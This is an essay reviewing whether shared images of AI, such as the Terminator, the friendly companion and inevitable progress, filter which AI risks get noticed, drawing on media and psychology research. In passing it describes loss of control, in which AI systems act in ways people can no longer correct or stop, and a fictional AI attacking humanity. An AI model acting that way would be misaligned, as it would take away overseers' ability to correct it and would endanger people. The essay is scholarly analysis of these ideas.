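# Whether Popular Images of AI Decide Which AI Risks Get Noticed

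## AI imaginaries and the claim that they filter risks

An AI imaginary is a widely shared picture of what artificial intelligence is and what future it will bring. Some people picture a machine that turns on its makers, others a friendly helper, and others progress that nobody can stop. Several schools of thought hold that these pictures influence which dangers the public and policymakers notice. Sceptics answer that people learn about the risks of AI from events and their own experience, and that the pictures matter much less.

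A small mismatch shows what the first group has in mind. AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots*, a web page about misconceptions, reproduces an article and a tweet on AI in insurance, each with a picture of a robot. Insurance software has no body. If it does harm, the harm is likely to be an unfair premium or a wrongly refused claim, and a robot is no help in imagining either. As the Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) pointed out, the dominant stories concern human-like machines, while much real AI sits inside larger systems, such as those that help doctors detect breast cancer. Often the robot is a sinister one. When a Google employee claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, most of the robot-uprising pictures in the coverage showed the Terminator, according to Chubb and Çetin (2022), in *We need better AI imagery for better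 science communication*. (They offer this as an observation and give no count.)

A silly picture doesn't prove that anybody missed anything. The insurance article was, after all, about insurance.

### What an imaginary is

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and technology studies, coined "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009 to describe how nations imagine their technological futures. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025) traces how Jasanoff widened the idea in 2015 to cover companies, social movements and professions. She then defined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", based on a shared idea of the social order that science and technology can bring about.

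To meet the definition, a vision must be shared. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* explains that one person's forecast does not count until other people adopt it and start working to make it real. Institutions must also support the vision, somebody must act it out in public, in speeches, budgets or product launches, and people must want it.

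The Terminator does not meet that last condition, because nobody wants the future in the film and no ministry or company works to bring it about. Jasanoff included "desirable" in the definition on purpose. Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, a chapter of a master's thesis, explains that she sees efforts to build new technologies as starting from hopes of social progress, with fears attached to those hopes.

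She did leave some room for feared futures. A 2024 post on the anthropology blog CASTAC quotes a second wording from 2015, which adds "or of resistance against the undesirable". The post is about Dutch flood defences, where the imaginary is the faith that engineers can keep the sea out, rather than the fear of the sea itself. By the same logic, a killer machine would not qualify as an imaginary on its own, but an organised effort to prevent one might. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses the term in roughly this way. It compares three imaginaries of AI risk, and one of its three texts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity and wants governments to be able to halt its development.

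Most writers on AI use "imaginary" even more loosely, and writers on other subjects use it loosely too. Hendriks and colleagues counted 1,823 publications up to December 2021 that cited the founding texts, but only 306 articles met their test of real engagement with the concept. They warn that repeated application can cut the concept off from its theoretical roots. The loose sense is still useful for comparing the effects of feared and welcome pictures of AI, because it covers any widely shared picture. "Sociotechnical imaginary" can then be reserved for pictures that meet Jasanoff's stricter conditions.

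An imaginary differs from a narrative, a frame and a metaphor. A narrative tells a story, with characters and events. *The Terminator* is a narrative, while the general expectation that clever machines will turn on people is an imaginary. A frame selects some aspects of an issue to suggest a particular problem, cause and remedy. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes frames as more explicit than imaginaries and more tied to a single issue. A metaphor describes one thing as another, as when people call a computer program a brain. An article in The Conversation (2026) attributes hype, fear and a false sense of inevitability to misleading metaphors of AI. These differences matter for evidence because a short experiment that shows people a film clip or a reworded news story tests a narrative or a frame, whereas an imaginary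 builds up over decades.

### The menace, the companion and the march of progress

The menace imaginary pictures AI as a hostile machine that turns on humans. It is much older than computers. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) traces it from Talos, the bronze giant of Greek legend, through *Frankenstein* to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots destroying their masters. *The Terminator* has been the standard version since 1984. Reason's article *The Terminator* (2024) describes the plot as an AI perceiving humanity as a threat and attacking, first with nuclear weapons and then with metal skeletons that can pass for people. The article also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complaining that in the company's early days "every article about us used the same Terminator photo". According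 to Better Images of AI's *A Guide for Users and Creators* (2023), the film is among the stock images that dominate news stories, book covers and policy reports.

Critics of the menace imaginary disagree about what it hides. Many have immediate harms in mind, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, misinformation, surveillance and job loss. Others worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people can no longer correct or stop, whether suddenly or by gradual handover. At its worst, loss of control is an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control of its future. These critics accept fear of AI but object to films that make the danger look like a robot with red eyes.

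In the companion imaginary, AI is a friendly assistant or partner. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's announcement of its review, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a cat from Japanese fiction. Western examples include the golden attendants who serve the god Hephaestus in the *Iliad* and C-3PO in *Star Wars*. Companies use the same image. The Royal Society describes an advertisement in which a mother sets up Amazon's Alexa to coach the father before she leaves him alone with their child.

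The risk here is dependence, an emotional or practical reliance on AI that weakens a person's judgement, skills or relationships. Some fiction depicts this risk. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, humanity relies on and worships a vast system that then fails. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, a survey of 300 works, pairs the hope that AI will fulfil people's desires with the fear that people will become redundant to each other. The complaint therefore has to be that the friendly picture circulates far more widely than stories about dependence.

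In the progress imaginary, AI is beneficial and inevitable, so the task is to keep up or win. This imaginary owes less to novelists and comes mostly from company announcements, investors' manifestos and national strategies. Oldenburg and Papyshev's example is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), in which the investor Marc Andreessen claims that more technology can solve any material problem. They also cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as an inevitable and disruptive force.

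*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies Jasanoff's strict definition to the corporate vision of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. This vision fits the definition best. A company's leader presents it in public, and the company stands behind it. Critics accuse it of hiding the danger of power concentration, in which AI may give a few firms, states or individuals lasting control over others.

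The images of AI as menace and as progress can also reinforce each other. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that promises of salvation and warnings of apocalypse both make AGI look urgent and unavoidable. If so, one image can gain influence without weakening the other.

### What "decide" could mean

The statement that imaginaries decide which risks get noticed has at least three readings, and the evidence needed for each is different.

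In its strongest form, the claim that imaginaries filter risks means that people cannot notice a danger that has no place in the prevailing picture of AI until that picture changes. *The Compulsory Imaginary* comes close to this when it argues that imaginaries exclude alternative paths from what is "imaginable at all". A single danger that became a public issue without a ready-made story would refute the claim, and *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) suggests a possible example. The 25 scholars interviewed for the study named *The Terminator* more often than any other work of science fiction. Yet they expected privacy and surveillance to be at the front of people's minds, and several mentioned the Facebook and Cambridge Analytica scandal, which happened before there was a documentary about it. The study reports what experts believe about the public and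 did not measure public opinion, but its findings fit poorly with the idea that one image controls what people notice.

A more modest reading is that imaginaries make some risks more likely to be noticed than others. Of two equally serious dangers, the one that resembles the familiar picture of AI gets noticed sooner, by more people, or on less evidence. The Royal Society makes a similar point when it says that too much attention to humanoid robots "could overshadow" existing problems of bias, accuracy and privacy. Because this is a claim about degree, testing it requires measuring the size of the effect, which could be real but too small to matter.

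Imaginaries may also merely reflect concerns that have other causes. The Royal Society's own case study of genetically modified crops makes this plausible. The crops became, in the report's words, a "lightning rod" for wider worries about globalism, corporate control and the legacy of colonialism. Similarly, someone who distrusts technology companies or fears for her job may mention the Terminator because it comes to mind easily. Without the film, she would still be worried but would describe the worry differently.

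An imaginary has a filtering effect if it causally influences which risks people notice, beyond what the risks themselves and events explain. This includes cases where imaginaries determine which risks people notice and cases where they only make some risks more likely to be noticed, but not cases where they merely reflect other concerns.

The methods used in research on imaginaries are unlikely to settle whether popular images of AI filter which risks get noticed. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Methodological Pointers* recommends interpretive comparison, which does not necessarily look for causal connections that hold across cases. According to the theory behind the concept, visions and technology also shape each other. That is a sensible view, but it leaves open how much of today's worry or calm about AI any given image produced.

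### From culture to policy

A film can normally affect a law only if it shapes news coverage, that coverage shapes public concern, and that concern shapes policy. Any one of these steps can fail even when the other two work.

Popular culture could plausibly influence news coverage of AI. According to the Royal Society, news outlets short of time and money fall back on familiar, sensational headlines and a stock set of images, and in Britain the Terminator is the preferred image for stories on AI safety. But editors can illustrate any article with a robot, so the pictures alone do not show that familiar stories about AI affect which risks journalists write about. Evidence for that effect would also have to rule out the news itself as the explanation, since a prominent scientist's warning of extinction would be newsworthy even if the film did not exist.

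A survey that finds more concern about AI among people who see more coverage of it doesn't show that the coverage caused the concern, because people who already worry about AI may read more about it. Researchers also have to distinguish a risk's salience, or how readily it comes to mind, from how likely or serious people judge it to be when asked. A woman might never mention biased hiring software unprompted and still call it very serious when a pollster reads it from a list. A filter on which risks people notice would affect what she mentions unprompted, but the pollster's list would hide that effect. Theories of attention include several accounts of how coverage could produce such a gap.

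The Royal Society says prevalent stories about AI can influence policymakers either directly or by resonating with the public, so a story could shape policy without moving voters. Oldenburg and Papyshev find traces of their three imaginaries in several governments' policies, but they concede that it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers' imaginaries", and mention lobbying and media exposure as possible routes. Their evidence is similarity between texts, and they use one text to represent each school. A 2025 US executive order calls for action to "retain global leadership" in AI, but its drafters may have been influenced by a story about progress, by companies or by concern about a rival. To show that a story influenced policy, a study has to separate its effect from those of lobbying, expert advice and recent incidents.

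### Overlooked by what standard

Judging that a risk is overlooked requires some measure of how much attention it deserves. Without one, a finding that newspapers give a tenth of their AI coverage to discrimination could support the claim that the topic gets too little coverage or too much.

Measured harm is the most concrete candidate standard. A researcher would count the people whom AI systems have injured, cheated or wrongly refused, and compare the count with the attention each risk gets. This works tolerably for immediate harms that leave a record, but badly for dependence and power concentration, which build up slowly and rarely produce a single identifiable incident. Extinction would always score zero, so a researcher who adopts this standard has more or less decided in advance that the menace imaginary attracts too much attention.

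Experts can include dangers that have not happened yet when they rank risks, but they disagree with one another and grew up watching the same films as everyone else. Their judgement also becomes outdated. Chubb and colleagues interviewed scholars in the summer of 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and almost all of those who discussed superintelligence thought it belonged in fiction. By that standard, any public attention to loss of control was a distraction, but few people would now rely on a 2020 panel to settle the question.

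The remaining candidate for a baseline is the public's own considered view. Researchers can compare the risks that people name off the top of their heads with those that concern them after they have heard evidence and discussed it. If the two lists differ, something has kept the missing risks out of mind, and researchers can find this out without overruling the public. The Royal Society ran an exercise of this kind with the pollsters Ipsos MORI, in which members of the public discussed machine learning with leading scientists. But the organisers set the agenda, which was the near-term use of machine learning in settings such as health care, marketing and policing. Participants would form considered views about those subjects, and an exercise on the long-term control of AI might well have produced a different list.

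## How stories and images could direct attention

Researchers in psychology, media studies and political science have proposed several ways a familiar image could steer attention towards some risks and away from others. Most of them worked before AI became a public issue, and their examples were crime, elections, pollution and war. Their theories describe different effects, though they are easy to confuse. A film might make a danger seem more likely, bring it to mind faster or change whom people blame for it, and it could do any of these without reducing attention to other dangers.

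### Availability

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, demonstrated it by asking 152 people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of words in English texts. Words that start with K, for example, are easier to think of than words with K in third place, but a typical text contains twice as many of the latter. All five consonants are more common in third place, yet 105 people thought that most of them were more common in first place.

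Fame makes names easier to recall, much as a first letter does for words. In another of their studies, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of them famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners asked whether the list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

Those questions have right answers, but nobody can look up the frequency of machine uprisings. Tversky and Kahneman discuss unique events of this kind only at the end of their article, and only speculatively. They suggest that people try to construct a story that leads to the event. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems impossible or very unlikely, and if one compelling story does, it seems probable. They think many readers will have noticed this after watching a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war. They also suggest that producing one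 specific scenario may make it harder to produce others, particularly ones that end differently.

The argument made by critics of the menace imaginary works only if *The Terminator* makes rival scenarios harder to think of, as well as making a robot war feel likely. Those scenarios include a bank's software refusing loans and officials gradually handing their decisions to machines. A researcher could test this by showing people a vivid account of an AI uprising, asking how likely they think one is, and then asking them to list other ways AI could do harm. If their estimates are higher than a comparison group's but their lists are just as long and varied, availability explains the fear of robots but not the neglect of other risks.

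Experience can also limit what people imagine, which supports the sceptics' case. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study of flood plains in which people seemed to worry only about losses as large as those from floods they had recently lived through.

### Cascades

Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) extended the heuristic from individuals to whole societies. Its main case is Love Canal, an American neighbourhood beside a chemical waste dump. Suppose a few residents say the chemicals are causing cancer. A neighbour who knows nothing about the chemicals concludes that her friends cannot all be wrong. Another has doubts but keeps quiet because he does not want to look callous. The next person hears only alarm, cannot tell that some of it is feigned, and becomes alarmed herself. Each person who speaks up makes the danger easier for others to bring to mind.

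Kuran and Sunstein distinguish between an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others seem to believe, and a reputational cascade, in which people go along with others to win approval. An availability cascade usually mixes the two. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start one on purpose "availability entrepreneurs", whether they work for campaign groups, companies or the government.

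On this account, public moods can differ greatly even when the evidence is the same, depending on whether a cascade starts and which one. Kuran and Sunstein's example is nuclear power, which the French widely accepted and many Americans feared. In *Precautions against What*, Sunstein (2005) again used availability and cascades to help explain why nations notice different risks.

One of the smaller examples in the 1999 article is the danger from deer. American herds had grown fifty-four-fold since the 1940s and were causing injuries and deaths on the roads. The news media seldom mentioned this, though they reported constantly on industrial waste, and many people who feared pollution everywhere still thought of deer as the harmless animals in Disney's *Bambi*. Kuran and Sunstein blame the news for the neglect of deer. They use *Bambi* as an illustration and do not measure the film's effect,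 though it has an obvious parallel in the friendly robot that hides the risk of dependence.

They also describe an "unavailability cascade", in which doubt about a risk disappears as alarm about that risk grows. The term could mislead anyone looking for evidence that the Terminator hides other risks, because the doubt and the alarm concern the same risk. As alarm over Love Canal grew, a resident who thought the press was overreacting found fewer neighbours willing to agree with her. This did not affect a neighbour who worried about some other danger. If extinction from AI set off a similar cascade, it would silence people who find extinction far-fetched. Some of those people also campaign against biased software and might well feel silenced in general, but the theory gives no reason to expect less talk about bias.

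A large amount of alarming information does not always change what people do, either. Kuran and Sunstein concede in a footnote that a significant share of gay American men still had unprotected sex in the late 1980s, after years of heavy reporting on AIDS.

A sudden rise in concern about AI that followed public statements, without a new incident or scientific finding, would be a sign of a cascade. If reputation contributes to the cascade, people should also express more worry in public than in anonymous surveys. If concern instead rose and fell with incidents, that would suggest events were driving it.

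### Agenda-setting

News outlets may influence which issues people consider important even when they don't change anyone's opinion. McCombs and Shaw first tested this idea directly in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), using data from the 1968 US presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and asked what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they analysed the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied nearly all the town's political news.

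McCombs and Shaw then compared how much emphasis each main issue received in the news with how often voters named it. The correlation was +0.967 for prominent news items and +0.979 for minor ones, where +1 is a perfect match. However, Zhu (1992) notes in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* that the comparison covered only five campaign issues. A near-perfect match is much easier to get with five points than with fifty. McCombs and Shaw also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so they did not show that any individual's concerns followed the newspaper that person read.

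McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove influence, and they considered other explanations. They thought it implausible that voters and journalists were responding to the same events, because few voters could follow a presidential campaign except through the media. Five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four originated in Chapel Hill, which made it less likely that the outlets were giving readers what they already cared about. The results also made selective reading a less likely explanation, because among people who leaned towards a candidate, concerns matched the whole of the news better than news about their own side in 18 of 24 comparisons.

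The argument about common events is weaker for AI than it was for the 1968 campaign. Hardly anyone met Richard Nixon, but an office worker can see her employer replace a colleague with software without reading about it in a newspaper. In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), two of whom ran the original study, reviewed scores of later ones and found the evidence mixed but mostly favourable, especially for issues that do not touch most people directly, such as foreign policy and government scandal. If AI follows this pattern, coverage should have more influence on concern about extinction than on concern about jobs.

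To test whether agenda-setting holds for AI, researchers would need to compare the ranking of AI risks by news coverage with the order in which people name them, unprompted, some weeks later. Content analyses of AI news provide the first ranking. If people kept naming privacy first while newspapers gave most of their space to another risk, agenda-setting would not hold for AI.

### Attributes and frames

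The Chapel Hill study dealt with whole issues, such as civil rights. The second level of agenda-setting concerns attributes, the aspects of an issue or a person that coverage emphasizes. If AI is the issue, its attributes include discrimination, job loss and extinction, so the question of which AI risks get noticed belongs mostly to the second level.

The evidence at this level is patchier. McCombs, Llamas and colleagues (1997), in *Candidate Images in Spanish Elections*, compared media coverage of candidates in Spain's 1995 regional and municipal elections with voters' images of them, and concluded that the media influenced those images. Weaver and colleagues report that in Pamplona, one newspaper's picture of the parliamentary candidates correlated with voters' at +0.57 and another's at only +0.27, while the newspapers' picture of the mayoral candidates showed little correlation with voters'.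 In Taipei's 1994 mayoral race, press coverage seemed to influence which qualities voters associated with a candidate, but age, party, education and ethnicity better predicted whether they rated those qualities favourably. That result fits the distinction between salience and judged seriousness. Coverage might make people associate AI with extinction without persuading them that extinction is a serious prospect.

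The most suggestive case comes from Texas, where the share of people who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime rate was falling. Weaver and colleagues report Salma Ghanem's finding that public concern correlated with newspaper coverage of crime (+0.70), and slightly more closely with the number of stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person (+0.78). The difference between the two correlations is too small to support much of a conclusion. But concern rising while crime fell is close to what a filtering effect would look like. A comparable finding for AI would be growing fear of a particular harm while careful records showed it becoming rarer.

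More coverage can also go with less concern. In Germany's 1990 election campaign, the tabloid *Bild* increased its coverage of the former East Germany, yet its more frequent readers attached less importance to the region's problems. Klaus Schoenbach and Holli Semetko, who found this, attributed it to the paper's optimistic tone. Critics of the progress imaginary could cite this example, since a newspaper that reported cheerfully on automation every day might leave its readers less worried about their jobs than if it had not covered the subject.

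Framing concerns how coverage leads people to interpret what they notice. In Robert Entman's 1993 definition, which Weaver and colleagues quote, a frame can suggest a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Suppose a bank's software turns down qualified applicants for loans. One newspaper presents this as discrimination by the bank and calls for fines. Another presents it as proof that people are handing too much power to machines and calls for a ban on automated decisions. Because both cover the same harm, a researcher who only counted topics would see no difference between them.

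Scholars disagree about whether framing is anything more than second-level agenda-setting. Dietram Scheufele argued in 2000 that agenda-setting makes an issue easier to retrieve from memory, while framing changes how people interpret the information they receive. On this account, if readers of the two articles about the bank recalled the same harm equally well but named different culprits and remedies, framing would be at work. If they named the same culprits and remedies, the framing would have had no effect, however often they remembered the story. Experiments that vary headlines about AI can tell the two processes apart only if they measure both recall and interpretation.

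### Long exposure

Imaginaries build up over decades, and cultivation theory, which the American communication scholar George Gerbner developed from the late 1960s, deals with similarly long-term exposure. Gerbner thought that many television programmes told much the same stories, and that people who watched a lot of television would gradually come to see the real world as similar to the one on screen. In *Living with Television* (1976), he and Larry Gross asked people questions such as how likely they were to encounter violence in a given week. They offered one answer close to official statistics and one closer to television drama. Heavy viewers chose the television answer more often than light viewers did.

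One objection is that heavy television viewers differ from light viewers in other ways. In a 1979 Toronto study, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found that people who watched more television were more afraid of crime, but were also more likely to live in neighbourhoods with more crime. Once the researchers accounted for neighbourhood, the overall link between viewing and fear almost disappeared.

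A study of AI would face the same problem, since people who love science fiction may also know more about computers. It would have to compare people who have watched many films about hostile machines with similar people who have watched few, and ask both groups how AI is most likely to cause harm. If the first group more often expected a machine to turn hostile, and less often mentioned a faulty or misused one, that would support cultivation. If the groups gave the same answers, that would count against the theory but not disprove it. *The Terminator* is so well known that it may have influenced everyone, and comparing heavy and light viewers cannot detect an effect that everyone shares.

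### Psychological distance

Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010) that people think more abstractly about events that feel more distant. An event can feel distant because it is far away in time or space, happens to people unlike oneself, or is merely hypothetical. For example, a person may think of locking a door tomorrow as putting a key in a lock, but of locking one next year as securing the house.

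Trope and Liberman's theory suggests that most people think of extinction from AI in broad terms, with few details, because it is hypothetical and lies in the future. A wrongly refused loan is real and present, although for a comfortable reader it may still be something that happens to other people. If people attend more to what feels near, immediate harms should get more attention than extinction, yet critics of menacing stories and images of AI complain of the reverse. They could reply that a film makes an abstract danger feel near by showing a metal skeleton in a recognisable street. However, the theory concerns how people represent distant events, and does not imply that they ignore them.

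The theory is easy to test on AI. Researchers could describe the same loss of control as happening in two years or in fifty, at home or abroad, and see whether people describe the nearer version more concretely. If people did not, the theory would have failed for AI. If they did, but were no quicker to mention loss of control afterwards, distance would affect how people think about the danger but not whether they notice it.

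### A finite pool of worry

None of the mechanisms so far guarantees that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. A "finite pool of worry", a phrase the psychologist Elke Weber popularised in her work on climate change, would explain such a trade-off. On this view, people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about others. The distraction hypothesis is the same idea applied to AI, with worry about extinction reducing worry about immediate harms.

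The COVID-19 pandemic worried many people quickly, which let researchers test whether a new worry displaces an older one. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in Britain before the pandemic and again in June 2020, and found that concern about climate change had not fallen. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) distinguished worry from attention. They found that attention to climate change declined as attention to the virus grew, but people who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about the climate. If anything, the two worries tended to go together.

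So people's attention may be limited even if their capacity for worry is not. A study of AI risks therefore has to measure worry about each risk on its own scale, because a survey that asks people to choose their greatest fear makes them put one risk above the others, whatever they feel. The distraction hypothesis predicts that people who become more afraid of extinction will become less worried about bias when asked about bias alone. If both worries rise, either the amount people can worry is not limited, or they have not yet reached the limit.

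### Crowded official agendas

Governments have a firmer limit, because a legislature has only so many sitting days and a minister can attend only one meeting at a time. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy to explain how subjects get onto the government's agenda. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials learn that something is wrong from statistics, feedback on existing programmes or a focusing event such as a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before there is demand for them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government, organised interests and the national mood. When the three come together, a window opens briefly, and people try to attach the proposals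 they already favour to the current problem.

On Kingdon's account, an image of AI could enter the problem stream by helping to turn a condition that people put up with into a problem they want to solve, or it could alter the national mood, but it would not supply a workable proposal. A frightening film might therefore get one danger discussed while a duller danger with a bill already drafted became law. There would be evidence that images matter beyond this if two AI risks had similar evidence, proposals and political backing, but the one that resembled the familiar picture reached the agenda sooner. If a government passed a major AI law with no proposal in circulation beforehand, Kingdon's theory would need revising.

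Zhu went further than Kingdon and described the whole process as zero-sum, meaning that one issue can rise only if another falls. He pointed to limits at every stage. In 1992 a network newscast had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* had room for about eight. New channels and magazines added more news but did not give audiences more time or mental capacity. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average. Budgets, which Zhu considered the best measure of what a government has decided to act on, are limited by definition.

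His test used public opinion rather than decisions by officials. It covered 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991 and three issues: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the economic recession. Zhu took the percentage of Americans who called each one the country's most important problem and set it against the number of stories on the *Times* front page and the three networks' evening news. In simplified form, his model was

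ΔP = b × Σ(M × Q) − c × Σ(N × P)

where ΔP is the change in the percentage of people concerned about an issue. M is the previous week's coverage of that issue and Q the percentage then concerned about a competing one, so the first term stands for people whom the coverage wins over. N is coverage of the competing issue and P the percentage concerned about the original one, so the second term stands for people who drift away.

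As Zhu expected, coverage of the deficit and coverage of the Gulf War each drew people's attention away from the other issue, with about equal strength. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, which Zhu attributed to reporters' repeated speculation about what the deficit and the war would do to the economy. Coverage of the recession had no statistically significant effect on concern about the other two issues. Zhu still considered competition the general rule because four of his six results pointed in the predicted direction, but two of those four were the statistically insignificant effects of recession coverage.

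There are other reasons for caution. Zhu assumed that people moved only among these three issues, which together accounted for about 40% of poll answers, and he called this assumption unrealistic. The poll also builds in some competition by asking for the most important problem, since a person who switches her answer from the deficit to the war may still worry about the deficit. And the clearest shifts followed the invasion of Kuwait and a shutdown of the federal government, so events influenced the answers along with coverage. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022), a study of American public opinion from 1958 to 2020, still described it as unsettled whether issues mainly compete or cooperate.

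The recession may be the best guide to how coverage of one AI risk affects attention to others. Stories about extinction and job loss concern the same technology, and often the same companies, so one could easily remind readers of the other. After a surge of coverage about extinction, fewer people should name immediate harms if Zhu's zero-sum rule holds for AI, and more should if AI risks behave like the recession.

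### Shares and amounts

Claims about crowding out often confuse the share of stories on other risks with the number of those stories. Suppose a news outlet runs 100 stories on AI risks in one year, 5 of them on extinction, and 200 the next year, 40 of them on extinction. The share of stories on all other risks, such as bias, jobs and surveillance, falls from 95% to 80%, but their number rises from 95 to 160. Extinction has crowded out the other risks only if crowding out is measured by share.

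The effect on readers depends on how much they read. Someone who reads every story sees 160 on other risks in the second year, up from 95 in the first. Someone who reads 20 AI stories a year, chosen at random, sees about 16, down from about 19. The same drop would occur in a parliamentary committee that had time for 20 hearings a year and divided them in the same proportions as the outlet's stories. Attention to one risk reduces the amount given to others only if the total cannot grow enough to make room.

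The theories therefore call for different measurements.

| Theory | What a researcher has to measure |
|---|---|
| Availability heuristic | Amounts: how many vivid examples a person has met, along with how easily she recalls them and how likely she thinks the danger is |
| Availability cascade | Amounts over time: how many people voice a concern in public, and how fast the number grows |
| Agenda-setting | Shares: the emphasis on one issue relative to others (doubling all the coverage would leave McCombs and Shaw's correlations unchanged) |
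| Second-level agenda-setting | Shares: how coverage of a single issue, such as AI, divides among its attributes |
| Framing | Neither: the causes, judgements and remedies inside each story |
| Cultivation | Amounts: total exposure over many years, and how consistent the message was |
| Psychological distance | Neither: how near and how concrete a danger seems |
| Finite pool of worry | Amounts of worry, with a separate scale for each risk |
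| Official agendas | Shares of a fixed total, such as hearings or money, where a smaller share also means a smaller amount |

Whether a risk's share of coverage rises or falls can depend on which total is used. Suppose 30 of the outlet's 100 stories on AI risks in the first year concern discrimination, and 50 of 200 in the second. Discrimination has dropped from 30% to 25% of the coverage of AI risks. But if the outlet publishes 10,000 stories a year on all subjects, discrimination by AI has risen from 0.3% to 0.5% of its news. A reader who follows AI closely might notice the decline, but the subject has become more prominent for everyone else.

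## The case that the Terminator image crowds out everyday harms

People who complain that the Terminator crowds out everyday harms seldom say whether they mean that those harms get a smaller share of attention or less attention overall. The complaint is older than ChatGPT. Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *Nature* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the systems that hospitals, courts, banks and employers already used. They wrote that nobody had agreed on how to assess those systems' effects on people over time, yet the public debate was mostly about hypothetical situations, above all a machine clever enough to rule or destroy humanity.

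The distraction hypothesis now has a psychological version and an institutional one. According to the psychological version, vivid stories of doom keep duller harms out of people's minds. According to the institutional version, talk of doom steers money, experts and official meetings towards future dangers, which suits companies that would rather discuss the future than pay for the damage they do today. Either version could be true without the other. For example, voters might worry about biased software as much as ever while a ministry spent its whole AI budget on preventing extinction.

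### Harms without a villain

Crawford and Calo's examples suggest why everyday harms might be hard to keep in mind. One comes from a 2015 study of a system that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations but recommended sending home patients with asthma, who were at high risk. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so the records used to train the system rarely showed them as needing further care. Nobody involved meant any harm, and only someone who knew how the hospital kept its records could see the danger.

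Other harms show up only in statistics. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that software for estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. A defendant cannot discover this disparity from his own case. Crawford and Calo also pointed out that such harms fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged, so better-off newspaper readers are unlikely to learn about them firsthand.

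The psychological version assumes that narratives "can determine what is salient" about a technology, as Odell and McCarthy (2017) write in *The stories we tell about technology*. A scholar whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who both write about superintelligent AI. The scholar said that they tell "wonderful stories" that make catastrophe very easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, warned of the dangers of AI in 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged people to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and added that experts had been warning about present risks for years. An article in The Conversation likewise called superintelligence even more speculative than human-level AI, and pointed to the risks of automated decisions in social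 media and the labour market.

Crawford and Calo described the debate as they saw it. They did not measure whether thinking about a robot uprising makes people less likely to think of a biased loan decision. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since run experiments that come closer to testing this. Besides the image of AI as a menace, Crawford and Calo criticized the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, which commentators had applied to driverless cars. They wrote that it offers little help with deciding how safe such a car should be before it goes on the road, or whether the money would be better spent on public transport.

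Crawford and Calo were mainly concerned with the attention of researchers, and seeing *The Terminator* presumably doesn't make researchers forget about hospital software. What researchers work on depends a good deal on funding, and Crawford and Calo ended by asking governments, foundations and companies to fund more studies of AI's social effects, which brings their argument close to the institutional version.

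### Strong and weak AI narratives

*Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) provides terms for both versions. Computer scientists use "strong AI" for a hypothetical machine with all the intellectual abilities of a human, and "weak AI" for software that performs a limited task. A strong AI narrative attributes humanlike or superhuman faculties to machines. A weak AI narrative is about what existing systems do, such as translating a text or recognising a face. "Weak" describes the kind of AI in the story, not how much harm it can do.

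The distinction between strong and weak AI narratives differs from the one between fiction and news. Steven Soderbergh's film *Kimi* (2022), a thriller about voice assistants and surveillance, is a weak AI narrative, while newspapers often produce strong ones by writing about chatbots as if they were nearly human. Strong narratives also need not be menacing. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who believed that the language model LaMDA was sentient, called it "a sweet kid" who wanted to help the world. So even if strong narratives dominate the debate, the Terminator image may not be the cause.

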